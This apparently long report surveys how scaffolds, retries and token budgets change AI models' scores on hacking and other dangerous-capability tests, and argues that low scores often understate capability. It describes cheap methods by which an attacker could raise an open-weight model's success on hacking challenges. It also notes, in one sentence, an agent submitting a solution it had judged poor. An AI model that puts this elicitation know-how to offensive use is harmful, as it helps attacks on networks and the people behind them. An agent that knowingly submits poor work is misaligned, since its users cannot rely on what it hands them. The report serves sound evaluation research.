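The results for weaker models suggest that Naptime alone did not produce GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from it. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model benefits from such a scaffold only if it can chain several tool calls together without a mistake, which smaller models seldom manage. Meta's test did not reveal this ability, which GPT-4 Turbo had and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly lacked.

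Gemini 1.5 Flash scored poorly partly because the instructions never mentioned a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score after 20 tries rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. An evaluator who saw only the first score could easily have mistaken the effect of unclear instructions for a lack of skill.

### Smaller gains on memory corruption

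Naptime helped less on Meta's second set of memory tests, called advanced memory corruption, which require a model to crash a program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime and 20 tries, but much of this increase had other causes.

Glazunov and Brand had changed the test by adding AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that makes memory errors easier to detect. With Meta's prompt and one try, this change alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that some of the programs had an unintended easy solution, so they removed it and reran everything.

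On the corrected tests, still with AddressSanitizer, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single try was 0.26 with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with Naptime. Over 20 tries, it was 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. Naptime lowered the single-try scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.22 to 0.19, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.27 to 0.22.

Extra tries helped more when the models also had tools. With Meta's prompt, scores levelled off at or before 20 tries, probably because a model that gets no feedback on why it failed tends to repeat the same mistake. With Naptime, the Gemini models were still improving after 20 tries.

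### Did Naptime overturn Meta's conclusion?

Glazunov and Brand rejected Meta's measurements but largely agreed with its view of what models could do in practice. They wrote that the tools still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's exercises always contain a flaw, which the model always reaches in the same way, whereas much of the work in real software is deciding where to look. Glazunov and Brand retested only the memory tests, but Bhatt and colleagues had also pointed to models' failures on database attacks, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and most models scored zero.

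The retest therefore changed the scores but not the verdict, although the reason for the verdict was now different. Meta had inferred from low scores that models were not dangerous. After Naptime, anyone defending that conclusion had to argue that the tests were too easy to show danger, which did not depend on Meta's low scores. A developer that had relied on those scores would have been right about the threat for the wrong reason, and would have had no warning when the threat became real.

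### Hacking exercises for high-school students

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, carried out a similar retest in December 2024 on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 CTFs from a practice site for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reports that Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. The team had excluded the other 15, mainly because they needed web pages that no longer existed or required the model to read images.

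Earlier results were much lower. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, which Turtayev and colleagues give as 29%. The benchmark's creators reported 40% for GPT-4, and a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA reached 72%.

The teams used different models, so some of the increase might have come from better models rather than better elicitation. Turtayev and colleagues tested several combinations of model and agent on the same 85 tasks, which allows a rough estimate of how much came from the models.

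| Agent | Model | Tries per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Plain agent | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Plain agent | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Plain agent | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Palisade's agent | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Palisade's agent | GPT-4o, with o1-preview making the plan | 5 | 81 |
| Palisade's agent | GPT-4o mini, with o1-preview making the plan | 5 | 71 |

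With the plain agent and one try, GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks, about the same share as Gemini 1.0 had. With Palisade's agent and five tries, it solved 93%. Having the newer o1-preview make the plan solved two more tasks. By this count, newer models directly account for about three of the 66 percentage points between 29% and 95%. The rest came from a better agent and more tries. Giving the plain agent ten tries instead of one added 17 tasks, and switching to Palisade's agent added another 36 with half as many tries.

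The calculation assumes that Gemini 1.0 would have gained as much from the new agent as GPT-4o did, but Naptime showed that weaker models sometimes gain very little. With Palisade's agent, GPT-4o mini solved ten fewer tasks than GPT-4o. Turtayev and colleagues did not test Gemini 1.0, so they could not show that DeepMind had missed a comparable ability in its own model. A high score on school-level exercises also does not contradict Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which described the strongest Gemini models as able to solve entry-level hacking challenges but weak at longer exploration and planning.

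Several improvements contributed to the gain. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the agent's features one at a time, it solved two to eight fewer tasks after each removal. Going back to the benchmark's original way of reading the model's commands caused the largest drop. The plain agent had also failed for trivial reasons, often finding the hidden string but running out of turns before it could submit it.

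Palisade's lead over EnIGMA may be smaller than it appears. EnIGMA's 72% is its score on all 100 tasks, including the 15 that Palisade removed. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 85% of the rest, and the lead is 10 points instead of 23.

The 95% may also be too high. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks on the same tasks that it used for the final score, for example by installing software that the model had tried to use. The agent would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar exercises. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, since an agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different task. Turtayev and colleagues tested this by telling an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks. It got nine right, but seven of those may have been easy, and the test did not settle the question. Memorised answers would distort a comparison between two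 models more than one between two agents that use the same model.

The retest is more relevant to OpenAI's August 2024 rating of GPT-4o as Low for hacking. Turtayev and colleagues cite the GPT-4o system card as an example of research that their results contradict. They showed that GPT-4o could do more than a plain agent revealed. But the rating also reflected professional-level CTFs, of which GPT-4o had solved 1%, and Palisade did not retest those. A better agent might have raised that figure too, though nobody can tell from school-level exercises whether it would have risen enough to change the rating.

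### What an attacker could add for $36

Naptime and Palisade's agent both depended on experts who studied how models fail. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could gain without that expertise. The attacker used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, whose weights anyone can download, and got no help from people or stronger models. The attacker had only a small computing budget and a signal that showed whether an attempt had worked.

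Within these limits, they tested five ways to improve the agent:

- giving it more tries at each task
- allowing more steps within a try
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign its own scaffold

Wei and colleagues split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for developing the agent and 36 for testing it, which avoids much of the tuning problem in Palisade's result. The original agent succeeded on 58% of its tries at the test tasks. With eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor, for less than $36, the best method raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

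The most effective method was to have the model review its failed attempt and rewrite the task instructions before trying again. This solved more tasks than the same number of independent tries and needed only one extra model call per retry. A pass@k score covers only repeats of the same attempt, so it can understate what an attacker would achieve by revising the instructions after each failure.

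Five rounds of training on only 33 successful attempts also improved the model's results on the test tasks. After ten rounds, its answers were less varied, so extra tries helped less. Redesigning the scaffold produced some better versions, but the results fluctuated a lot.

These gains are relevant only where an attacker can start again after a failure, because the original score is for one try and the improved score counts success after several. An attacker can retry when analysing a program on their own computer, but not when guessing at a login page that locks the account after a few errors. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. Their test set was small and easy, and the model they tested was weaker than the leading commercial models of 2025.

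They also compared their five methods with those that developers had used. By their account, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini allowed 12 tries at each hacking task and Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30, but neither company varied the other four factors. The UK and US government institutes that tested o1 before release varied both the number of tries and the number of steps. Wei and colleagues suggest that evaluators at least keep raising both numbers until scores stop improving, and then publish evidence of the plateau.

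### A retest that found no gain

Better-known scaffolds do not always produce better results. METR, whose time horizon measurements developers and outsiders often cite, usually makes them with two general-purpose scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one.

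Critics suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they were. Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised them for their own models. If those agents did far better, METR's time horizons would be too short, and any verdict that relied on them would be too reassuring.

In February 2026, METR reported how Claude Opus 4.5 performed in Claude Code compared with an earlier measurement in ReAct, and how GPT-5 performed in Codex compared with Triframe. To judge the role of chance, it resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex was slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant.

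METR checked several ways the comparison could have been unfair. It read the transcripts of tasks where the commercial agents did much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected scores where the software had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, which hardly changed the time horizon.

The transcripts suggest that the commercial agents had no advantage because their makers designed them for users who check on the work and reply. Nobody replies in METR's tests, yet GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

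Scaffolds may still affect time horizons despite this result. METR acknowledged that its versions of the commercial agents were still rough and that small changes could bring moderate improvements. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for use with Codex. METR doubted that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a doubling would equal about seven months of progress at the rate that Bengio and colleagues cite. METR's preliminary results also suggested that each model did better in the METR scaffold used for the comparison than in METR's other scaffold, so the commercial agents were compared with scaffolds that suited the models well.

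### Scaffolds on a public leaderboard

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares how much models and scaffolds matter, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public leaderboard that runs models on benchmarks in areas including programming, web browsing and scientific work. The leaderboard usually tests each model in at least two scaffolds, one built for the benchmark and one for general use.

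The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

The specialist scaffold improved every model's score on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis tasks. But on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, it raised some models' scores and lowered others. If one model beat another on GAIA in the first scaffold, there was only about a 58% chance that it would do so in the second.

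Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on which general scaffold they used as the baseline, and that specialist scaffolds may be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work well elsewhere. Their main finding also concerns performance at a given cost, whereas ruling out a capability depends on the best the model can do at any cost.

A later analysis of the same leaderboard found less difference between the influence of models and scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied almost 30,000 runs and put the odds at about even on which had more influence on overall scores. They were 84% confident that scaffolds had more influence on which individual tasks an agent solved. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but solve different tasks.

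Their analysis also shows why a developer cannot fix this problem by adding more tasks. Suppose that an evaluator wants to rank models by ability and has an unlimited number of tasks. The reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

*V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(match) / *n*)

where *V*(model) is how much models differ whatever the scaffold, *V*(match) is how much particular models benefit from particular scaffolds, and *n* is the number of scaffolds tested. If the two kinds of variation are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, because extra tasks only measure the same pairing of model and scaffold more precisely. On the actual leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than 0.1.

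Results from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, are similar. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the best and worst scaffolds for the same model typically differed by 15.6 percentage points, while the best and worst models in the same scaffold differed by 12. Some of these differences come from noise or undisclosed changes. When developers submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, the results typically differed by 5.4 points.

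METR's tie is compatible with the leaderboard's wide range. The leaderboard shows that a model can do much worse in one scaffold than in another, while METR tested whether a model that already had a suitable scaffold would do much better in a famous one. METR's question matters more for a rule-out, because a wide range of scores is harmless if the developer's scaffold was near the top of it but serious if it was near the bottom.

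### A comparison planned in advance

Leaderboards collect whatever results are available, so differences between scaffolds can reflect differences in settings. Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, testing five models in three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three tries per question. He published his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

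The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, the model took separate roles to make a plan, carry out the steps and rate its progress. In the third, it wrote a complete plan and then followed it.

The largest difference was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels. It answered 56% of questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold.

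The 28-point difference excludes many attempts by the Anthropic models that failed because of a software fault, mostly in the second and third scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. That is probably too low, since some of them would have succeeded without the fault. But 28 may be too high if the fault tended to affect harder questions.

The other qualification is that the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. The ReAct loop gave the model a web browser to operate page by page, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the ReAct loop therefore measure the combined effect of tools and structure. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus 4.7 by similar amounts, which is consistent with the tools causing much of the gain. But both scaffolds also began with a plan, which could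 also explain why they helped.

Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold did not hold on the harder questions. Excluding failed attempts, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds of any model, slightly larger than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model he tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another leading model, varied by only six points. The three-role scaffold clearly helped Anthropic's models on these questions but had no clear benefit for Google's or OpenAI's.

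Other evidence suggests the gap between scaffolds can narrow as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results on a version of SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range may have narrowed partly because the benchmark was becoming too easy, with even bad scaffolds solving most of the tasks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stronger model needs less elicitation, especially on tasks that are still hard for it.

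### When the scaffold matters

The largest gains came when the first test lacked something the task required. Meta's prompt did not let models run a program or see the result of a guess, though any competent person would do both. Naptime allowed both, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from almost zero to perfect. METR's scaffolds already let models run code, see errors and continue, so Claude Code and Codex could add little. A low score from a single reply is therefore much weaker evidence for ruling out a capability than the same score from an agent that could work through the task.

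The model also has to be good enough to use the scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make good use of Naptime's tools, and a complicated scaffold can make a weak model worse by giving it more ways to fail. Scaffolds therefore make the biggest difference for a model that has most of the skills a task needs but keeps failing at one step. A model near a dangerous capability threshold is likely to be in that position, so the highest-stakes verdicts are also among the most sensitive to elicitation.

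A scaffold can also cause a capable model to use a poor method. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on CORE-Bench, which requires an agent to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks when run in Codex but only 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent but fewer in Anthropic's Claude Code.

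Nadgir and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. In Codex, GPT-5.4 almost always took its answers from the code's output. In CORE-Agent, it read them off an image of a chart in 56% of runs, often after it had given up on running the original code. Across all the models, agents that found and fixed the specific fault in the code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Codex agents made direct fixes in 82% of cases, compared with only 49% for CORE-Agent agents. GPT-5.4 could solve most of the tasks, but CORE-Agent led it to approach them badly.

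This kind of mismatch is hard to predict from the design of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models tested on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Yet METR found ReAct as good as Claude Code for Opus 4.5. The largest gap in the τ-bench test, 27 percentage points for GPT-4o, amounts to only four tasks. Even so, a developer has to try at least one other scaffold to know whether its own suits a new model.

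Leaderboard results suggest how much a poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites cases from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. A developer that tested each model only in its worse scaffold and set its warning level at 40% would have wrongly placed both models below that level.

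Gains from extra tries depend on whether the agent can tell when it has succeeded. Hacking exercises make this unusually easy, because the agent can check whether a program crashed or a hidden string is correct. It can make many poor attempts and keep the one that works. Tasks like designing a persuasive experiment have no such check, so someone has to pick out the good attempt. The large gains from Naptime and Palisade's agent may therefore not carry over to biology or AI research.

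Gundlach and colleagues recommend estimating a model's maximum capability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Even the best scaffold's score can be too low. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved each of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks in at least one of three scaffolds, but neither solved all 39 in any single scaffold. Some of the extra successes may be due to chance, since three scaffolds give a model three tries, but an attacker who can switch scaffolds after a failure benefits either way.

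## Retests with larger compute budgets

A model with a suitable scaffold can still fail a test because it runs out of budget. Evaluators limit each attempt, usually by tokens, turns (single actions, such as running a command), hours or dollars. These limits keep tests affordable and comparable. But when an agent reaches one, the evaluator normally records a failure, as if the agent had given up or submitted a wrong answer.

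### How a cap turns unfinished work into failure

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, treat a score as a curve over computing power instead of a single number. For tasks that a model either solves or does not, the score at a budget of *t* tokens is

*S*(*t*) = (attempts that first succeed within *t* tokens) / (all attempts)

Suppose two of ten attempts succeed within 1 million tokens, and three more succeed between 1 million and 10 million. The model scores 20% under the smaller cap and 50% under the larger one. Evaluators can plot the score at every cap up to 10 million from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens each success took. METR (2026) points out that this is an approximation, because an agent may work differently when given a smaller budget.

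A token cap affects the longest tasks first. In *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. AISI found that this minimum scales with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so an eight-hour task needs roughly four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Under a fixed cap, an agent can make a full attempt at short tasks but may run out of tokens before it can finish the longest ones. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Still, the tasks that most resemble a real attack tend to be long, so a cap is most likely to hide the abilities that matter most to a rule-out.

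### Hacking tests with 10 to 50 times the usual budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported results from some of their private hacking tests, run with higher limits on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the record of earlier work so that an agent could continue after filling its context window.

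AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but by less.

Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Written as a formula, this is

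success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. The pattern makes small budgets misleading and large ones expensive. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, and gaining the same amount again would take 1 billion tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

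AISI notes that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not measure how much the scaffold contributed. Neither organisation compared its results with a particular developer's verdict.

### "The Last Ones"

In the clearest example of a minimum budget, no model that AISI tested finished a cyber range called "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and then extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

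An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, however many attempts each model had. Ten such attempts would use more than three times as many tokens as one attempt of 30 million, but they would all fail. Pass@k, the usual way to allow for persistence, cannot correct for a cap below the minimum the task requires. McFadyen and colleagues found a milder version of this on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, where three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt that used the same total number of tokens.

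Counting completed steps can show evaluators that a result is a lower bound, because an agent that never finishes the task may still be completing new steps when it reaches the compute cap.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed results for five models given up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped making progress before the limit, probably because it lacked the necessary skill. Three others were still improving at 100 million tokens. A claim that Sonnet 4.5 could not finish the range would have held up, but the same claim about those three would have remained untested at higher budgets. Finishing the range does not prove that a model has a dangerous capability, because the network has no defenders and the attacker starts with access to it.

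### Gains outside hacking

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in other fields. All the models used the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed saving it. An attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct.

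The table gives the average gain between the largest budget in common use and the budget in the study. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, to put the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
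| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond their usual budgets. This conclusion fits SWE-Bench Pro better than TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench scores were rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores, although that rate is a rough extrapolation from a small change. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to TerminalBench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows only 15 minutes, so most published attempts end much earlier. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain,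 because it comes from only twelve problems.

AISI's summary of this research gives larger numbers. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (5 million for Humanity's Last Exam) improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The summary does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

The 22% gain is almost certainly relative. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 percentage points over the same range, and Humanity's Last Exam scores rose by 11.9 points over a wider one, so neither could have gained 22 points on average. The FrontierMath average rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative gain of 23%. The 25% software gain is probably relative too, which would mean that scores rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%. Reading it as 25 percentage points would nearly double the effect.

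Some of the gains came from repeated guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when the software flagged wrong answers, but by only 9 when it did not. The smaller gain is probably the better guide for biology, where an agent can rarely check an answer immediately.

Readers often cannot tell whether a larger compute budget would have raised a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

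### Time horizons at two budgets

A token cap can also distort estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best models in mid-2026, it estimated a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the estimate rose from 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the longest task in its hacking suite would take an expert 12 hours, and that only six tasks would take eight hours or more. It also reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". A 14-hour horizon therefore depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks that AISI had described.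 The results support a horizon several times longer than 2 hours, but not a precise number.

AISI also found that the trend for the previous year's best models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller cap, AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, while token savings were less widespread. A token cap that barely affected 2024 models can therefore hide much of what a 2026 model can do. A developer that keeps its budget constant for comparison will most understate the capabilities of its newest models, which are the ones it is about to release.

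AISI had good reason to keep the 2.5-million-token cap for its trend, since it wanted to compare models over time and keep the horizon measurable. But the cap understates what models can do, as AISI acknowledged, so it would be a poor choice for ruling out a capability.

### Where extra tokens stopped helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000-token budget. The models had no tools in this test and could not check their answers, so working longer gave them little new information.

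The plateau holds for one long attempt, but perhaps not for other ways of using the same number of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them scored above the median, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Grading errors may explain some of this increase. A small model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers, and in a check against two stronger models it scored 17% of them much too high and 18% much too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but taking the best of ten attempts favours answers that the grader overrated.

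METR observed only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks in November 2025. It allowed up to 32 million, its highest budget until then, partly because a technical change made its scaffold use more tokens for each action. METR concluded that the models in its comparison were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets. Some scores rose just before the limit, but only because the scaffold prompted the model to submit its work when it had almost run out of tokens.

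METR's result appears to conflict with AISI's, which may be partly because software tasks differ from hacking tasks. AISI cited METR's work as a sign that the effect may not extend to all software engineering. The two groups also describe similar curves differently. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, but they counted a rise of as little as 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the token budget as improvement. METR might well have called a gain that small modest.

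Other evidence suggests that gains eventually slow but don't stop. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one gains 400 points, because the best solution is ten times as likely to come from the larger set. At the largest budgets, every system was still improving, but by less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget.

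In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that scores plateaued as token budgets grew, among models from every half-year period he examined. The budget at which scores peaked was generally larger in later periods. His curves mostly combine different models that used different numbers of tokens, so they are weak evidence about how much a particular model's score could rise with more tokens.

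A developer that wants to rely on a plateau has to show it for the specific model and task. Five million tokens were nearly enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's tasks, while 30 million were the minimum for "The Last Ones". AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to succeed once. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, which is the same as

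cost per success = average cost of an attempt / success rate

The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern that AISI and Irregular found on their harder tasks.

| Token cap | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 2% | $50 |
| 20 million | $4 | 20% | $20 |
| 100 million | $15 | 30% | $50 |

With a small cap, almost every attempt is wasted because the agent has to stop too early, while a very large cap lets agents keep spending money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, and AISI suggests using this point to choose a budget without overspending.

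That budget is sensible for predicting what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but too low for ruling out a capability. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would report a 20% success rate, although the model can reach 30%. An average over many tasks can also hide a few hard ones that the model solves only with a much larger budget.

The costs were small. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to about $20, with a few approaching $100. Almost any attacker could afford this, so a developer could not defend a rule-out on these tasks by calling the larger budget unrealistic. Developers can also afford thorough tests. At $10 per attempt, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550 per model.

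### Whether an expensive ability counts against a verdict

OpenAI's definition of High capability in hacking sets no limit on what an attacker may spend. Taken literally, it would cover a model that could carry out a qualifying attack only at a cost of $1 million.

However, if evaluators set no limit on the compute budget, they could rule out almost no capability. METR's review of capability measures quotes an account of AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero on one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. With an unlimited budget, a weak model with a reliable way of checking its answers can appear capable of nearly anything that blind search could find.

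AI costs are better compared with the cost of hiring a person to do the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI costs rise. Models may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more computing power relative to the human cost of the same task. The model loses some of its advantage over a person only in the second case.

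On "The Last Ones", the model has a large cost advantage over a human expert. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert work would cost $2,000. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost at most about $800 on average.

The advantage may shrink near the limit of a model's ability. The philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart of performance against cost and found some evidence that what agents cost per hour of human work was rising for the best models. His method may overstate the cost, because it divides the budget needed for the longest tasks a model can solve by a time horizon shorter than those tasks.

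Developers could avoid much of this dispute by including a spending level in the verdict. For example, the claim that a model cannot complete a given attack for less than $10,000 is testable, and a success costing $60 would disprove it. The claim would survive a success costing $10 million, though that result might still matter to a developer worried about hostile governments. The right spending level depends on the attacker that the threshold describes.

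Such a limit would need frequent revision. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a general index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 per year, though his estimates varied enormously with the method. At that rate, an ability that cost $10,000 would cost about $140 a year later. Much of the fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so it would be evidence against a forecast that the ability would stay too expensive for most attackers, but not against the verdict on the older model.

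## Independent benchmarks and outside evaluators

Developers choose the scaffold, the budget and usually the tasks when they test their own models. Outside evaluators make different choices, so comparing their scores with the developers' gives some idea of how much a result depends on who ran the test. Outside scores can be higher or lower. METR's RE-Bench score for the predecessor of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than twice Anthropic's, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got less than half of OpenAI's score for o3 on a mathematics test.

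### OpenAI's mathematics score for o3

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it said the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI had developed this benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote problems that can take an expert hours or days. The next-best model had solved only 2%, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Two days after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which solved about 10%.

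Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, treated the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. The discrepancy does not show that either figure was false, because the two tests differed in several ways.

The most important difference is probably computing power. When OpenAI announced the score, chief research officer Mark Chen said o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used far more computation per problem than usual. Candid.Technology concluded that the score was most likely an upper limit, achieved by a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI later released. Extra compute can plausibly produce a gap of this size. In AISI's later experiments, a tenfold larger token budget raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 points, though with newer models and only twelve problems.

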